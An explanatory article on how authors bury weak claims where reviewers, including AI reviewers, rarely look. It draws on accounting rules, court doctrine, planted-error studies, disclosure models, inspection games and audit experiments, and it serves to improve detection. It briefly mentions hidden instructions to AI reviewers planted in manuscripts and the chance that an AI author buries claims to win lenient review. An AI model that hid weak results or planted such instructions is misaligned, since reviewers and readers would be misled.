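# Detecting claims that authors deliberately bury where reviewers rarely look

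## What it means to bury a claim, and how reviewers divide their attention

A buried claim is a material claim, result or term that its author deliberately places where reviewers are unlikely to examine it. The reviewer may be a referee for a scientific journal, an engineer who approves a colleague's code, an auditor, or the other party to a contract. Increasingly it is an AI reviewer, a language model used alone or within a larger system to review a document. Reviewers read some pages more carefully than others, and authors often know roughly which pages get the least attention.

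In an invented example, a paper reports that pupils in a tutoring programme scored 12% higher than a comparison group. The abstract and main text both give this figure and mention a trial with 400 pupils, and the main text adds a chart. On page 27 of the appendix, in a paragraph about data processing, the authors write that they left out tutored pupils who attended fewer than half the sessions. Struggling pupils tended to stop coming, so this rule removes many of the worst scores from the tutored group. The difference disappears when those pupils are included. Nothing in the paper is strictly false, and a referee who read only the main text would have little reason to doubt the result.

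### Four conditions

The exclusion rule is a buried claim if it meets four conditions:

1. It is material: a reviewer who noticed it might reach a different decision.
2. It is weak, or unfavourable to the author's case.
3. It sits where reviewers pay little attention.
4. The author chose the place for that reason.

Accountants have developed the idea of materiality in the most detail. *Definition of Material* (2018), from the IASB, the board that sets international accounting standards, counts a fact as material if omitting, misstating or "obscuring" it "could reasonably be expected to influence" the decisions of the accounts' main readers. The older wording, "could influence", set the bar too low, since almost anything could influence somebody. It also ignored the harm done by immaterial clutter, so the board added "obscuring". The IPSASB's *Definition of Material* (2025) extends the change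 to government accounts. Both texts give the same five examples of obscuring: using vague language, scattering one matter across the document, lumping unlike items together, splitting like items apart, and hiding material information among immaterial information. Scattering and hiding are closest to burying because they work through the document's layout, which determines an item's prominence, or how easy it is to notice.

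American courts have a "buried facts" doctrine for disclosures to shareholders. In a 2001 opinion for a federal appeals court, Judge Rosenn described it as covering facts that a company hides in a voluminous document, or discloses so piecemeal that a reasonable shareholder cannot see what they mean together. In one earlier case, a 200-page merger statement presented an adviser's opinion that the deal was fair in bold type on page 2, but disclosed the directors' conflicts of interest and the adviser's lack of independence in appendices near the end. In another, a prospectus promised shareholders "similar" voting rights at the outset and revealed on the second-to-last page that the offer would substantially dilute them. In Rosenn's case, the court held that the company had not buried its disputed stock plan, because it had described the plan in a letter to all shareholders and again in a single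 section of the annual report.

The accounting definition and the doctrine, as Rosenn states it, both depend on how the presentation affects a reader, regardless of motive. Motive distinguishes a buried claim from a badly organised document, and it is the hardest of the four conditions to establish.

### Omissions, falsehoods and honest appendices

Where a statement appears in a paper doesn't affect whether it is false. A buried claim can be false, but it can also be true, like the exclusion rule on page 27, which accurately describes what the authors did.

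Burying a claim also differs from omitting it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing on a subject, from half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification. A hurried reader who misses a buried claim gets something like a half-truth, even though the whole truth is in the paper. More careful reading can expose a buried claim, but a reviewer can detect an omission only by noticing that something is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, created such gaps on purpose by deleting text from psychology papers, in one case the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their key measure.

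Most material in appendices and footnotes is there for ordinary reasons. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits the main text of 2027 submissions to nine pages and allows unlimited appendices. Its guidelines suggest putting complete proofs in the appendix and a full description of data processing in the supplementary material. By that standard, page 27 is a proper place for the invented paper's exclusion rule, but the main text lacks a sentence giving the rule and its effect on the result. Companies also produce long documents without trying to hide anything. The IASB heard that some treat disclosure requirements as a checklist, partly because auditors and regulators are then less likely to challenge them. Location alone is therefore poor evidence of burying, and showing intent requires further evidence, such as drafts, incentives or a pattern across many documents.

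### Why review is always partial

ICLR tells authors in the same guidelines that "reviewers are not required to read the appendix". The 2026 guidelines for one track of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also make reading supplementary material optional for reviewers. Workload is an obvious reason. An ICLR author with three or more submissions must review at least six papers, and the conference releases all reviews about six weeks after the submission deadline. Custom is another reason. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) describes an unwritten rule among human referees that the main body is the paper and the appendix merely supports it.

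Paying partial attention is also often sensible. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, compare a radiologist reading a scan to someone looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen. Someone who knows the kitchen does not search the floor, because the grinder is almost never there, and radiologists likewise learn to look at less of the image as they gain expertise. Reviewing a paper differs because an author can deliberately put a weak result where reviewers rarely look. Game theorists model this kind of contest as an inspection game.

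AI reviewers can take in a whole document at once, though the software around them sometimes prevents it. Ghosh and colleagues describe how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a paper by running text-extraction commands. By default, Codex passes the model about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of each command's output. When the output is longer, it keeps the beginning and end and drops the middle, which may well include page 27 of a long paper. The model receives the missing text only if it requests it. Even a model that has received every page may still criticize some parts far more than others.

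### Examined, then found

The chance that a reviewer catches a flaw is the chance that the reviewer examines the part containing it, times the chance that an examination finds it:

P(caught) = P(examined) × P(found, given examined)

Suppose a reviewer examines the main text with probability 0.9 and the appendix with probability 0.1, and finds a certain flaw 70% of the time when they examine the section containing it. The reviewer catches the flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if it is in the main text and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if it is in the appendix. An author who moves the flaw from the main text to the appendix, without rewording it, cuts the chance that the reviewer catches it by a factor of nine.

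Training the reviewer to find 90% of such flaws instead of 70% raises the chance of catching one in the appendix only from 0.07 to 0.09. Getting the reviewer to open the appendix three times as often raises it to 0.21. Extra reviewers help if they choose independently what to read. With three of them, the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − 0.93³, or about 0.20. If the three share the same habits, so that either all of them read the appendix or none does, the chance is 0.1 × (1 − 0.3³), or about 0.10, and adding more reviewers with those habits cannot raise it above 0.10.

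Some flaws are mismatches between two passages, so a reviewer has to examine both to notice them. The page-27 rule is partly this kind of flaw, because it looks harmless until someone connects it to the headline figure.

The line between examining and finding is less sharp than the formula suggests. Wu and Wolfe describe radiology's long-standing way of drawing it. A search error, in which the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality, is a failure to examine. The other two types are failures to find. In a recognition error the eyes land on the abnormality briefly and move on, and in a decision error the reader looks at length and wrongly dismisses it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that early work on chest X-rays put the boundary between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of looking. *From "satisfaction of search"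 to "subsequent search misses"* points out that a single cut-off can misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The same difficulty arises with documents. Whether a referee who spends four seconds on page 27 has examined it depends on how strict the standard is. The choice of standard changes which factor a miss is counted under, but not the product of the two.

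### Measuring attention

An attention share is the fraction of reviewers' time, comments or criticisms that goes to one part of a document. It is evidence of how likely a reviewer is to examine that part, but does not determine that probability. For example, an appendix can receive a tenth of all reading time because every reviewer skims it, or because a few read it closely and the rest never open it.

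Time is the most direct measure. Software can log how long a page stays on screen, but not whether anyone is reading it. Eye trackers are more precise. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) divided code into areas of interest and added up the fixations in each, counting a fixation whenever the eye rested on one point for more than 200 milliseconds. They also measured the jumps between fixations, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest scanning. Neither measure shows what the reviewer thought of the code, and a long fixation may reflect difficulty as easily as suspicion. The reviewing tasks were also small, with single files of about 77 lines and up to ten minutes for each. Asking reviewers what they looked at is no substitute, because Wu and Wolfe report that people remember where they have looked in a scene no better than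 they can guess where somebody else would have looked.

Comments are easier to collect because review systems already store them. A researcher can count how many fall on each file or section. The count doesn't capture silent reading, so if a section has no comments, reviewers may have skipped it or read it and found no problems.

Reviews seldom include page references, so researchers have to trace each criticism to its source. Ghosh and colleagues gave a language model the paper and the review and asked it to name up to two sections behind each weakness, or to answer "not specified" for a general remark. They counted a weakness as appendix-related if any of its supporting evidence came from the appendix, which includes criticisms that compare a main-text claim with an appendix table. The model can attribute a criticism to the wrong section. The method also does not test whether a criticism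 is correct or important, so a reviewer who raises only minor points about the appendix can still score high on attention to it.

### Planted errors and the statistics that go with them

None of these measures shows what a reviewer missed, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in an ordinary document. Researchers get around this by planting known errors in a document before giving it to a reviewer. The detection rate is the fraction of planted errors the reviewer reports.

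In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in three copies of each paper. Each copy normally had four errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers and the citations, and one of a general kind. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. A subtle numerical error might be a number whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Three language models from different companies then judged whether each review had reported each error, and the majority decided.

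A detection rate is the probability that a reviewer examines a passage multiplied by the probability that the reviewer then finds the error in it. To separate the two factors, a researcher must either also record where reviewers direct their attention or plant comparable errors in different parts of the document. A planted error is a buried claim only if the researcher deliberately puts it where reviewers seldom look. Zubeldia and colleagues and Litvak both caution that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that occur naturally in papers.

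A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who finds 7 of 10 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the reviewer finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. Researchers usually report such a range as a 95% confidence interval.

A high detection rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who objected to every sentence would achieve 100%. It has to be read alongside the number of false positives, which are reported flaws that are not real. False positives are harder to count than misses because, as Litvak notes, the original papers have problems of their own, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be right and has to be checked. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewer on an unaltered copy, then used language models and mechanical checks of the mathematics and numbers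 to sort its objections into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers themselves checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers, and measured detection separately with 90 planted mistakes. False positives can also help a buried claim escape notice, because an editor who receives forty objections, most of them baseless, may pass over the one about the claim on page 27.

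Some comparisons are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the worked example, the odds of catching the flaw are 0.63 ÷ 0.37, about 1.7, in the main text and 0.07 ÷ 0.93, about 0.075, in the appendix. The odds ratio is therefore about 23, although the chance of catching the flaw is only nine times as high in the main text. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances only for rare events. For example, chances of 2% and 1% give an odds ratio of 2.02. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means that the event is less likely in the first group than in the second.

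### Kinds of evidence

To fully demonstrate burying, a study would have to show that an author chose a place because reviewers neglect it, that reviewers missed the claim there, and that a decision would otherwise have been different. Most evidence covers only some of these steps. Mathematical models can show when hiding a flaw would benefit an author, but not whether anyone does it. Laboratory experiments in which some participants act as managers and others as auditors come closest to observing intent, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every choice, but the stakes are artificial. Records of code review and peer review show where reviewers direct their attention but provide little evidence of whether authors take advantage of it. Company filings and contracts show what authors put where when real money was involved, but their motives have to be inferred.

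Planted errors show which flaws AI reviewers miss, but only among those that researchers selected. Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript are unusually good evidence of intent because such text has little other purpose, though they target the reviewer's judgment more than its attention. Finding out whether an AI model would bury claims in its own work requires separate tests in which the model is the author and has something to gain from a lenient review.

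## Theory: when hiding a weak claim pays

According to the classic economic models of disclosure, hiding bad news should not work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Economists call this result unravelling. A seller with 100 apples says so, which leaves 99 as the most a silent seller could have, so a seller with 99 says so too, and so on down.

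Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In Grossman's model, statements cost nothing to communicate or verify. In Milgrom's, the buyer can also tell when the salesman is holding something back, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". A referee usually can't do that, because few people outside a project know how many analyses the researchers ran. In both models, buyers take in whatever the seller discloses, so moving a fact from page 1 to page 27 would make no difference.

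Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, say five out of twenty. The salesman reports the five most favourable, much as researchers with a nine-page limit might choose what goes in the main text. The buyer isn't fooled, because they know how the salesman chose and assume that the other fifteen facts are no better than the worst of the five. Limited capacity therefore misleads only readers who fail to draw this inference.

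### Readers who miss things

Shoppers seem to fail in this way. Before a US law required food labels to state fat content, the salad dressings that stated it were mostly low-fat. The fattier dressings lost market share once the labels appeared, which suggests that shoppers had not already taken a missing figure as a sign of high fat. *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) cites this case and offers a model to explain such failures.

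In the model, a fraction D of readers notice what a seller discloses, and a fraction W notice silence and work out what it implies. Everyone else goes on believing that the seller is average. The seller wants the highest average opinion among readers. Hirshleifer and colleagues expect D to exceed W, because a statement draws more notice than the absence of one. In that case sellers disclose only if their quality reaches a threshold:

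threshold = γ × (average quality of all sellers) + (1 − γ) × (average quality of silent sellers), where γ = (D − W) / D

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, with D = 0.8 and W = 0.4. Then γ is 0.5 and the threshold is about 33. A seller exactly at the threshold gets an average opinion of 36.7 whether they disclose or stay silent, and everyone below it stays silent. Sellers can hide because readers attend to statements more than to silence, so if D and W are equal, the threshold drops to zero and unravelling returns, even if both are low.

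The same model shows why burying a disclosure can work better than omitting it. Take a seller of quality 10. A prominent disclosure, which 80% of readers notice, produces an average opinion of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. Silence produces 36.7. A disclosure that only 10% of readers notice produces 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46, and the seller can truthfully say that the information was there all along. Hirshleifer and colleagues treat D as fixed, but an author can lower it by choosing the page. The figure of 46 assumes that readers who miss the appendix don't ask why the main text is silent on the point. If they did, burying would be less effective.

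In this model, closer reading of disclosures can lead more sellers to say nothing. If D rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while W stays at 0.4, the threshold for disclosure rises from about 17 to 33. Similarly, a reviewer who starts reading appendices carefully, without also asking what is missing from the paper, may lead some authors to omit a weak claim instead of burying it. Using a different model, Bertomeu, Hu and Liu found in *Disclosure and Investor Inattention* that disclosure first rises with investors' attention and then falls, because highly attentive investors recognise unfavourable news, which deters companies from volunteering it.

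Authors can also make a disclosure harder to absorb without moving it. *Limited Attention* (Lu, 2022) shows that adding detail to financial statements can make it harder for investors with limited capacity to extract information. Hirshleifer and colleagues add that a striking disclosure in one place can draw attention away from a disclosure elsewhere. In the laboratory experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), participants had to report private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and most of this obfuscation was profitable because readers made systematic mistakes, even though they understood that senders were using complexity to hide bad news. General suspicion therefore does not protect a reader who can't work out what a particular passage means.

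### When experts stop reading

Qu, Williams and colleagues, in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, prove that expert readers sometimes have good reason not to look for what other readers miss. They study a "beauty contest", a game in which players gain both by being right and by matching what other players do. Investors are often in this position, because the price they can get for a share depends on what other people think it is worth.

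In an invented example of the mechanism, investors believe a share is worth 100, and a complex disclosure would reveal whether it is worth 90 or 110. Each investor's penalty is half the squared distance between their estimate and the true value, plus half the squared distance between their estimate and the average of everyone else's estimates.

- If nobody else analyses the disclosure, the average stays at 100. An investor who also skips it expects a penalty of 50. One who reads it and learns that the value is 90 does best to estimate 95, for a penalty of 25, so reading saves 25.
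- If everybody else analyses it, the average moves to the true value. Skipping the disclosure now costs 100 and reading it costs nothing, so reading saves 100.

If the analysis takes effort worth 50, an expert should do it only when others will. Qu, Williams and colleagues call it "coordinated inattention" when experts decide to skip the analysis. In their laboratory experiments, rewards for matching others made capable participants less likely to analyse disclosures, especially when they thought others wouldn't understand the disclosures. Overconfidence and overestimating other people's ability partly offset this effect. The University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when the disclosures were simpler. In a related experiment by Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2022), participants could choose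 between a clear source with less content and an unclear one with more. They neglected the unclear source even more than theory predicted.

Referees who report separately have less reason to match one another than investors do. The mechanism is more plausible on a grant panel, where a member who raises a point from an appendix nobody else has read must persuade the rest of the panel.

### A worked inspection game

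In all these models the reader's attention is either fixed or aimed at the reader's own gain. An inspection game adds a reviewer who can choose where to look in order to discourage the author. In the simplest version relevant to burying, the reviewer has time for one deep check, of either the main text or the appendix. The author has a flawed result and can be honest about it, put it in the main text or put it in the appendix. An undetected flaw is worth less in the appendix because it persuades fewer readers there. The payoffs to the author are illustrative:

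| Author's choice | Reviewer checks main text | Reviewer checks appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 0 | 0 |
| Put the flaw in the main text | −10 | 10 |
| Put the flaw in the appendix | 6 | −10 |

Let p be the probability that the reviewer checks the main text and q = 1 − p the probability that they check the appendix. For now, a check always finds a flaw in the part it covers. The author's expected payoffs are:

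- flaw in the main text: 10q − 10p = 10 − 20p
- flaw in the appendix: 6p − 10q = 16p − 10

| p | Flaw in main text | Flaw in appendix | Author's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −8 | 4.4 | appendix |
| 0.7 | −4 | 1.2 | appendix |
| 0.6 | −2 | −0.4 | honesty |
| 0.3 | 4 | −5.2 | main text |

If a reviewer checks the main text with probability p, an author gains from putting a weak claim there when p is below 0.5, and from putting it in the appendix when p is above 0.625. From 0.5 to 0.625, the author gains from neither. A reviewer who checks the main text nine times in ten therefore protects it but gives the author a reason to hide the claim in the appendix.

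The frequency works only if authors also cannot predict which part of their own paper the reviewer will check. Suppose a reviewer checks the main text of the first six papers in every batch of ten and the appendix of the other four. Then p = 0.6 on average, but an author who knows their place in the batch can put the flaw in the part the reviewer won't check.

Real checks also miss things. If a check finds a flaw with probability s, the reviewer needs p of at least 0.5/s to protect the main text and q of at least 0.375/s to protect the appendix. Since p and q add up to 1, both conditions can hold only if

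0.5/s + 0.375/s ≤ 1, so s ≥ 0.875

With s = 0.7, the two probabilities would have to add up to 1.25, or five deep checks for every four papers. With only one check per paper, the reviewer's best choice is p ≈ 0.6, which leaves the author a gain of about 1.6 in either place. Choosing at random where to check reduces the gain from burying a claim but can't remove it unless the checks are good enough.

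The game makes the reviewer's job look easier than it is in two ways. First, it gives the author only two places to hide a claim. If a code supplement offered a third, worth 4 to the author, the reviewer would need to check it with probability 4/14, or about 0.29. The three probabilities would then add up to 1.16, so even perfect checks could not deter the author everywhere. Second, the game assumes that a claim hidden in the appendix is worth less to the author. But a buried claim is often an awkward qualification, like the exclusion rule on page 27 of the tutoring paper, and its author loses nothing by putting it where fewer people will see it. If the appendix is also worth 10, only perfect checks split exactly evenly will deter the author.

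### Published versions of the game

*Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), traces inspection games to work on arms control in the 1960s. The closest published match to the worked example is *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), which uses the example of a hospital that wants to stop employees from snooping in patients' records. The hospital can audit one of several targets, and the employee knows the audit probabilities and picks the most attractive target. A dummy target with no costs can represent the choice to break no rule.

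Blocki and colleagues prove that, outside some special cases, the hospital's best policy for each target is either to audit it just enough to make it no more tempting than the employee's best option, or not to audit it at all. A section of a document where a hidden flaw would gain the author almost nothing can therefore go unchecked, so the theory doesn't recommend dividing attention equally among sections.

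Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study agencies that check claims for benefits or credit. One of their examples is a US welfare programme whose applicants must state that they own less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, the audit probability that holds the value of a false claim down to u is

(gain − u) / penalty

Here the penalty is everything the claimant loses when an audit exposes the claim. In the worked game, discovery in the main text turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10, so the penalty is 20. In the appendix, it turns a gain of 6 into a loss of 10, so the penalty is 16. Setting u to zero gives 10/20 = 0.5 and 6/16 = 0.375, the same thresholds as before. Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing what people have claimed.

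In both papers the auditor commits to the audit probabilities in advance. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that without this commitment neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because inspecting is wasted effort when everyone complies, and people violate the rules when nobody inspects. The only equilibrium is for both sides to randomise, so some violations always remain.

Tougher penalties don't reduce crime in that equilibrium. In the version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal. The inspection rate equals the gain from crime divided by the punishment. Doubling the punishment therefore halves the inspection rate and leaves the crime rate unchanged. In peer review, the parallel would be referees checking less because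 their field punishes misconduct more severely.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows what commitment adds. The inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and uses a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability to decide when to inspect. The other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Once they have run out, it violates in every period that is left, up to the number of violations it had planned. A referee who reads from front to back until the time runs out is in a similar position. An author who can guess roughly where that happens knows that everything after it is safe.

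An individual referee can hardly commit to a way of choosing what to check, because authors never see how the referee chooses. A journal or conference could commit by picking sections at random for close checking and announcing the odds.

### Strategic risk

Most reviewers look hardest where they expect the most trouble, rather than checking at random, and auditors have formalised this as risk-based auditing. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes a weakness of this method, which is that a manager who knows which accounts look safe can misstate those. This is strategic risk, the risk that an author puts a flaw in a part because they expect the reviewer to check it lightly. Accounts that look safe could therefore contain far more undetected misstatements than an ordinary risk assessment suggests. The paper also reports an audit game in which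 participants did not naturally allow for strategic risk.

To catch honest mistakes, a reviewer should look where errors are most common, because people don't choose where to make mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 20 have an honest error in the main text and 5 have one in the appendix, and that a check always finds the error if there is one. A reviewer who always checks the main text catches 20 errors. A reviewer who checks the main text with probability p = 0.6, and the appendix otherwise, catches on average 12 errors in the main text and 2 in the appendix, which is 6 fewer in total.

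Now suppose that some additional authors would bury a flaw if they gained from it. A reviewer who always checks the main text misses all of these flaws, while a reviewer who randomizes with p = 0.6 deters these authors from burying them. If deliberate and honest flaws do equal harm, the random policy is better only if more than 6 in every 100 authors would bury something. The argument for checking unlikely places therefore depends on how many authors are strategic, which we can't determine from the theory.

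Past records won't settle the question either, because reviewers who seldom open appendices will find few flaws in them, which will make appendices look safe.

### Knowledge, penalties and honest errors

The worked game assumes that authors know p, but a rough idea is enough. Because the author's payoff rises linearly with p, only the author's average guess matters. An author who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 acts as if it were 0.7 and uses the appendix. A conference that tells authors reviewers need not read appendices gives them most of what they need to estimate p. Keeping the policy secret would protect only against authors who guess wrong, and Blocki and colleagues argue that audits, like cryptography, should work even when everyone knows the method. Openness may even help. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research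 suggesting that auditors can deter fraud by signalling how they plan to look for it.

Honest errors complicate deterrence as well as detection. If reviewers punish authors for careless mistakes or false alarms as severely as for deliberate flaws, an honest author's expected payoff falls below 0. With a 5% chance of losing 10, it is −0.5. At p = 0.6, the expected payoff from a flaw in the appendix was −0.4, so burying a flaw could become the better choice unless authors who bury flaws face the same risk of false alarms.

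The penalty is probably the least realistic assumption. A loss of 10 might be right for an accountant who commits fraud or a researcher who invents data, but it is too high for the tutoring paper. If a referee finds the exclusion rule, the researchers can reply that data processing belongs in the appendix, and the worst likely outcome is a request to move a sentence. Even a rejection may only send the paper to another journal. With a penalty of 2 instead of 10, the reviewer would have to check the main text with probability 10/12 and the appendix with probability 6/8, or about 1.6 perfect checks per paper. With no penalty, the reviewer would have to check both parts every time, for a total of 2.

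Discovery after publication could restore some of the penalty. Blocki and colleagues allow for this by letting outsiders such as journalists expose violations that the audit missed. But authors risk little blame for a true statement in an appendix, even if someone discovers it later. Reviewers can't rely on deterrence for buried claims of this kind, so they have to find the claims themselves.

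## Experiments in which managers hide misstatements from auditors

Inspection games assume that authors know roughly where a reviewer will look and act on that knowledge. Accounting researchers have tested this assumption in laboratory experiments where some participants play managers who can misstate a company's accounts and others play auditors with limited resources for checking them. An account is one category in the company's books, such as inventory or staff pay. A misstatement is a wrong figure in an account, whether the manager entered it deliberately or by mistake.

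### Misstating the accounts that look safe

Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, had participants play auditors and managers in a game with several accounts. Some accounts carried a high risk of error whatever the manager did, and others looked safe. The auditors shifted resources from the safe-looking accounts to the error-prone ones. The managers exploited this by deliberately misstating the safe-looking accounts more often than the error-prone ones, which comes close to a direct observation of burying.

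Bowlin also asked some of the auditors to predict what managers would expect them to do and how managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the safe-looking accounts. According to Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, they also used more resources overall and put almost all of the increase into those accounts. They could therefore check the safe-looking accounts without neglecting the error-prone ones. A referee with only one evening per paper might not be able to do both.

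Auditors with more resources used more of them, but asking auditors to predict managers' behaviour had much the same effect at every level of resources. This suggests that auditors who weren't asked neglected the safe-looking accounts mainly because they hadn't considered what managers might do, rather than because they had run out of resources.

A conference paper, *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, offers a reason for this blind spot. When accounts differed in their ordinary risk of error, auditors used that difference as a rule of thumb for dividing their effort and paid relatively little attention to managers' incentives. When accounts were equally error-prone, auditors responded more to the penalties managers faced, but they worked harder when penalties were large, whereas inspection games predict less checking. Referees may rely on a similar rule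 of thumb, because some parts of a paper visibly seem to matter more than others.

Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson (2014), in *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?*, found that participants in an audit-like role matched their effort to the level of risk less closely when the risk came from another person's intentional actions than when the same risk was unintentional. This could protect safe-looking accounts if it means auditors keep checking them, but it could also leave the riskiest accounts with too little checking.

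### Pointing auditors at other accounts

Managers can also try to change where auditors look. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) gave 76 auditors the financial statements of Flexpack, a fictional cardboard box maker, and asked them to look for unusual changes that might be errors. The auditors averaged four years of experience, and about two-thirds worked for the four largest accounting firms.

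Luippold planted an error that understated staff pay by about $450,000, just enough for Flexpack to beat analysts' profit forecast instead of missing it. To make the error harder to spot, Luippold split it between sales and administrative pay, and split the matching entry between two liabilities. Each of the four figures was off by about $225,000, more than twice the instructions' $100,000 threshold for a material error.

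Luippold then varied two tactics. In one, Flexpack's management warned that the employee responsible for long-term assets, such as equipment and goodwill, had left and been replaced by someone from the factory floor with little accounting experience. In the other, management planted two easily found errors in those same assets, which cancelled out, leaving profit unchanged. The table shows the results for all four combinations.

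| What the client did | Auditors | Found the pay error | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 19 | 31.6% | 0.19 |
| Easy errors, no warning | 19 | 31.6% | 0.17 |
| Warning about assets that were free of errors | 21 | 23.8% | 0.04 |
| Warning about assets that contained the easy errors | 17 | 47.1% | 0.27 |

The effectiveness score penalises false positives. An auditor who missed the pay error scored 0, and one who found it scored 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of error-free areas they also flagged. An auditor who found the error but also flagged three error-free areas therefore scored 0.25.

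Auditors did worst when the client had pointed them towards clean accounts and best when it had pointed them towards accounts with errors. Luippold, Kida and colleagues (2015) reported the same pattern in the published article, also called *Managing audits to manage earnings*.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the two warnings had different effects, but only weak evidence that either was better or worse than no warning. The gap between 23.8% and 47.1% is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gap in effectiveness scores, 0.04 against 0.27, is significant (p = 0.02). The score of 0.04 is not significantly different from the 0.19 that auditors achieved when the client used neither tactic (p = 0.12).

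Luippold also reports a larger gap, 6.7% against 43.8%, among the 65 auditors who had fewer than five false positives. That cutoff excludes four of the five auditors who found the pay error after a warning about clean accounts. Those five had flagged an average of 7.2 areas each, compared with 3.5 for the successful auditors who had faced neither tactic. The warning may therefore have reduced auditors' ability to pinpoint the error more than their ability to notice it. An audit team with seven suspect areas to follow up has less time for the one that contains the error.

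### Why finding errors can help

Auditors who received a warning and then had real errors to deal with did best. A simple theory of distraction, in which people have a fixed amount of attention, predicts that they would do worst, because the errors would use up effort that they needed elsewhere. As an example of such distraction, Luippold cites an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which people counted basketball passes in a video, and more than half of them failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

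The conclusions auditors draw from their findings may matter more than the effort they spend. When management warns of a problem and the auditor finds none, the auditor may conclude that the rest of the accounts are sound too. Errors in the area management flagged give the auditor reason to be suspicious. Auditors are trained to be sceptical, and Luippold suggests that finding errors in an area they already considered risky led them to examine everything else more closely.

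Two results complicate this explanation. The easy errors didn't affect detection when management gave no warning, so finding errors was not enough by itself to put auditors on guard. Also, the two groups that faced easy errors each spent about 40 minutes on the task and viewed about 100 pages, so if the warned group was more suspicious, it must have read the pages differently.

Auditors who were warned about accounts that were clean took the longest, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 35 for those who faced neither tactic. The times varied so much that a few slow auditors may account for much of the difference. Those in the warned group who missed the pay error still worked for an hour on average, so they evidently didn't stop early because they were satisfied. This suggests that a diversion can make a search less productive without making it shorter, in which case a log of total reading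 time would not reveal the problem.

When Luippold questioned the auditors after the task, about three-quarters agreed that managers may hide an error to meet a profit target, but only a quarter agreed that managers plant easy errors to distract auditors. The more sceptical auditors averaged 0.26 on the effectiveness score, compared with 0.07 for the less sceptical. However, because the questions came last, finding the pay error may have made some auditors more sceptical.

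Authors could use the same tactic in a paper. In the invented tutoring study, they might write in the main text that all the pupils came from one city, and then provide a careful check showing that this makes no difference. A referee who found that check sound might then trust the rest of the data handling, including the exclusion rule on page 27. Luippold's result suggests that the tactic would work better if the apparent weakness they pointed out proved harmless than if it were a real flaw.

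### Predictable and unpredictable checks

Managers can more easily choose where to hide misstatements when an auditor uses the same methods every year. *A classroom example of the deleterious effects of auditor predictability* (Spires and Ward, 2015) describes an exercise in which students play fraudsters and insert misstatements into an account. The instructor then audits the account both predictably and unpredictably. The students' decisions and the numerical examples show that predictability can greatly reduce the chance of detecting fraud.

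An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an auditor has time to check 60 of an account's 1,000 invoices. If the auditor always checks the 60 largest, a fraudster who inserts ten small false invoices runs no risk. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of checking at least one of the ten is about 46%.

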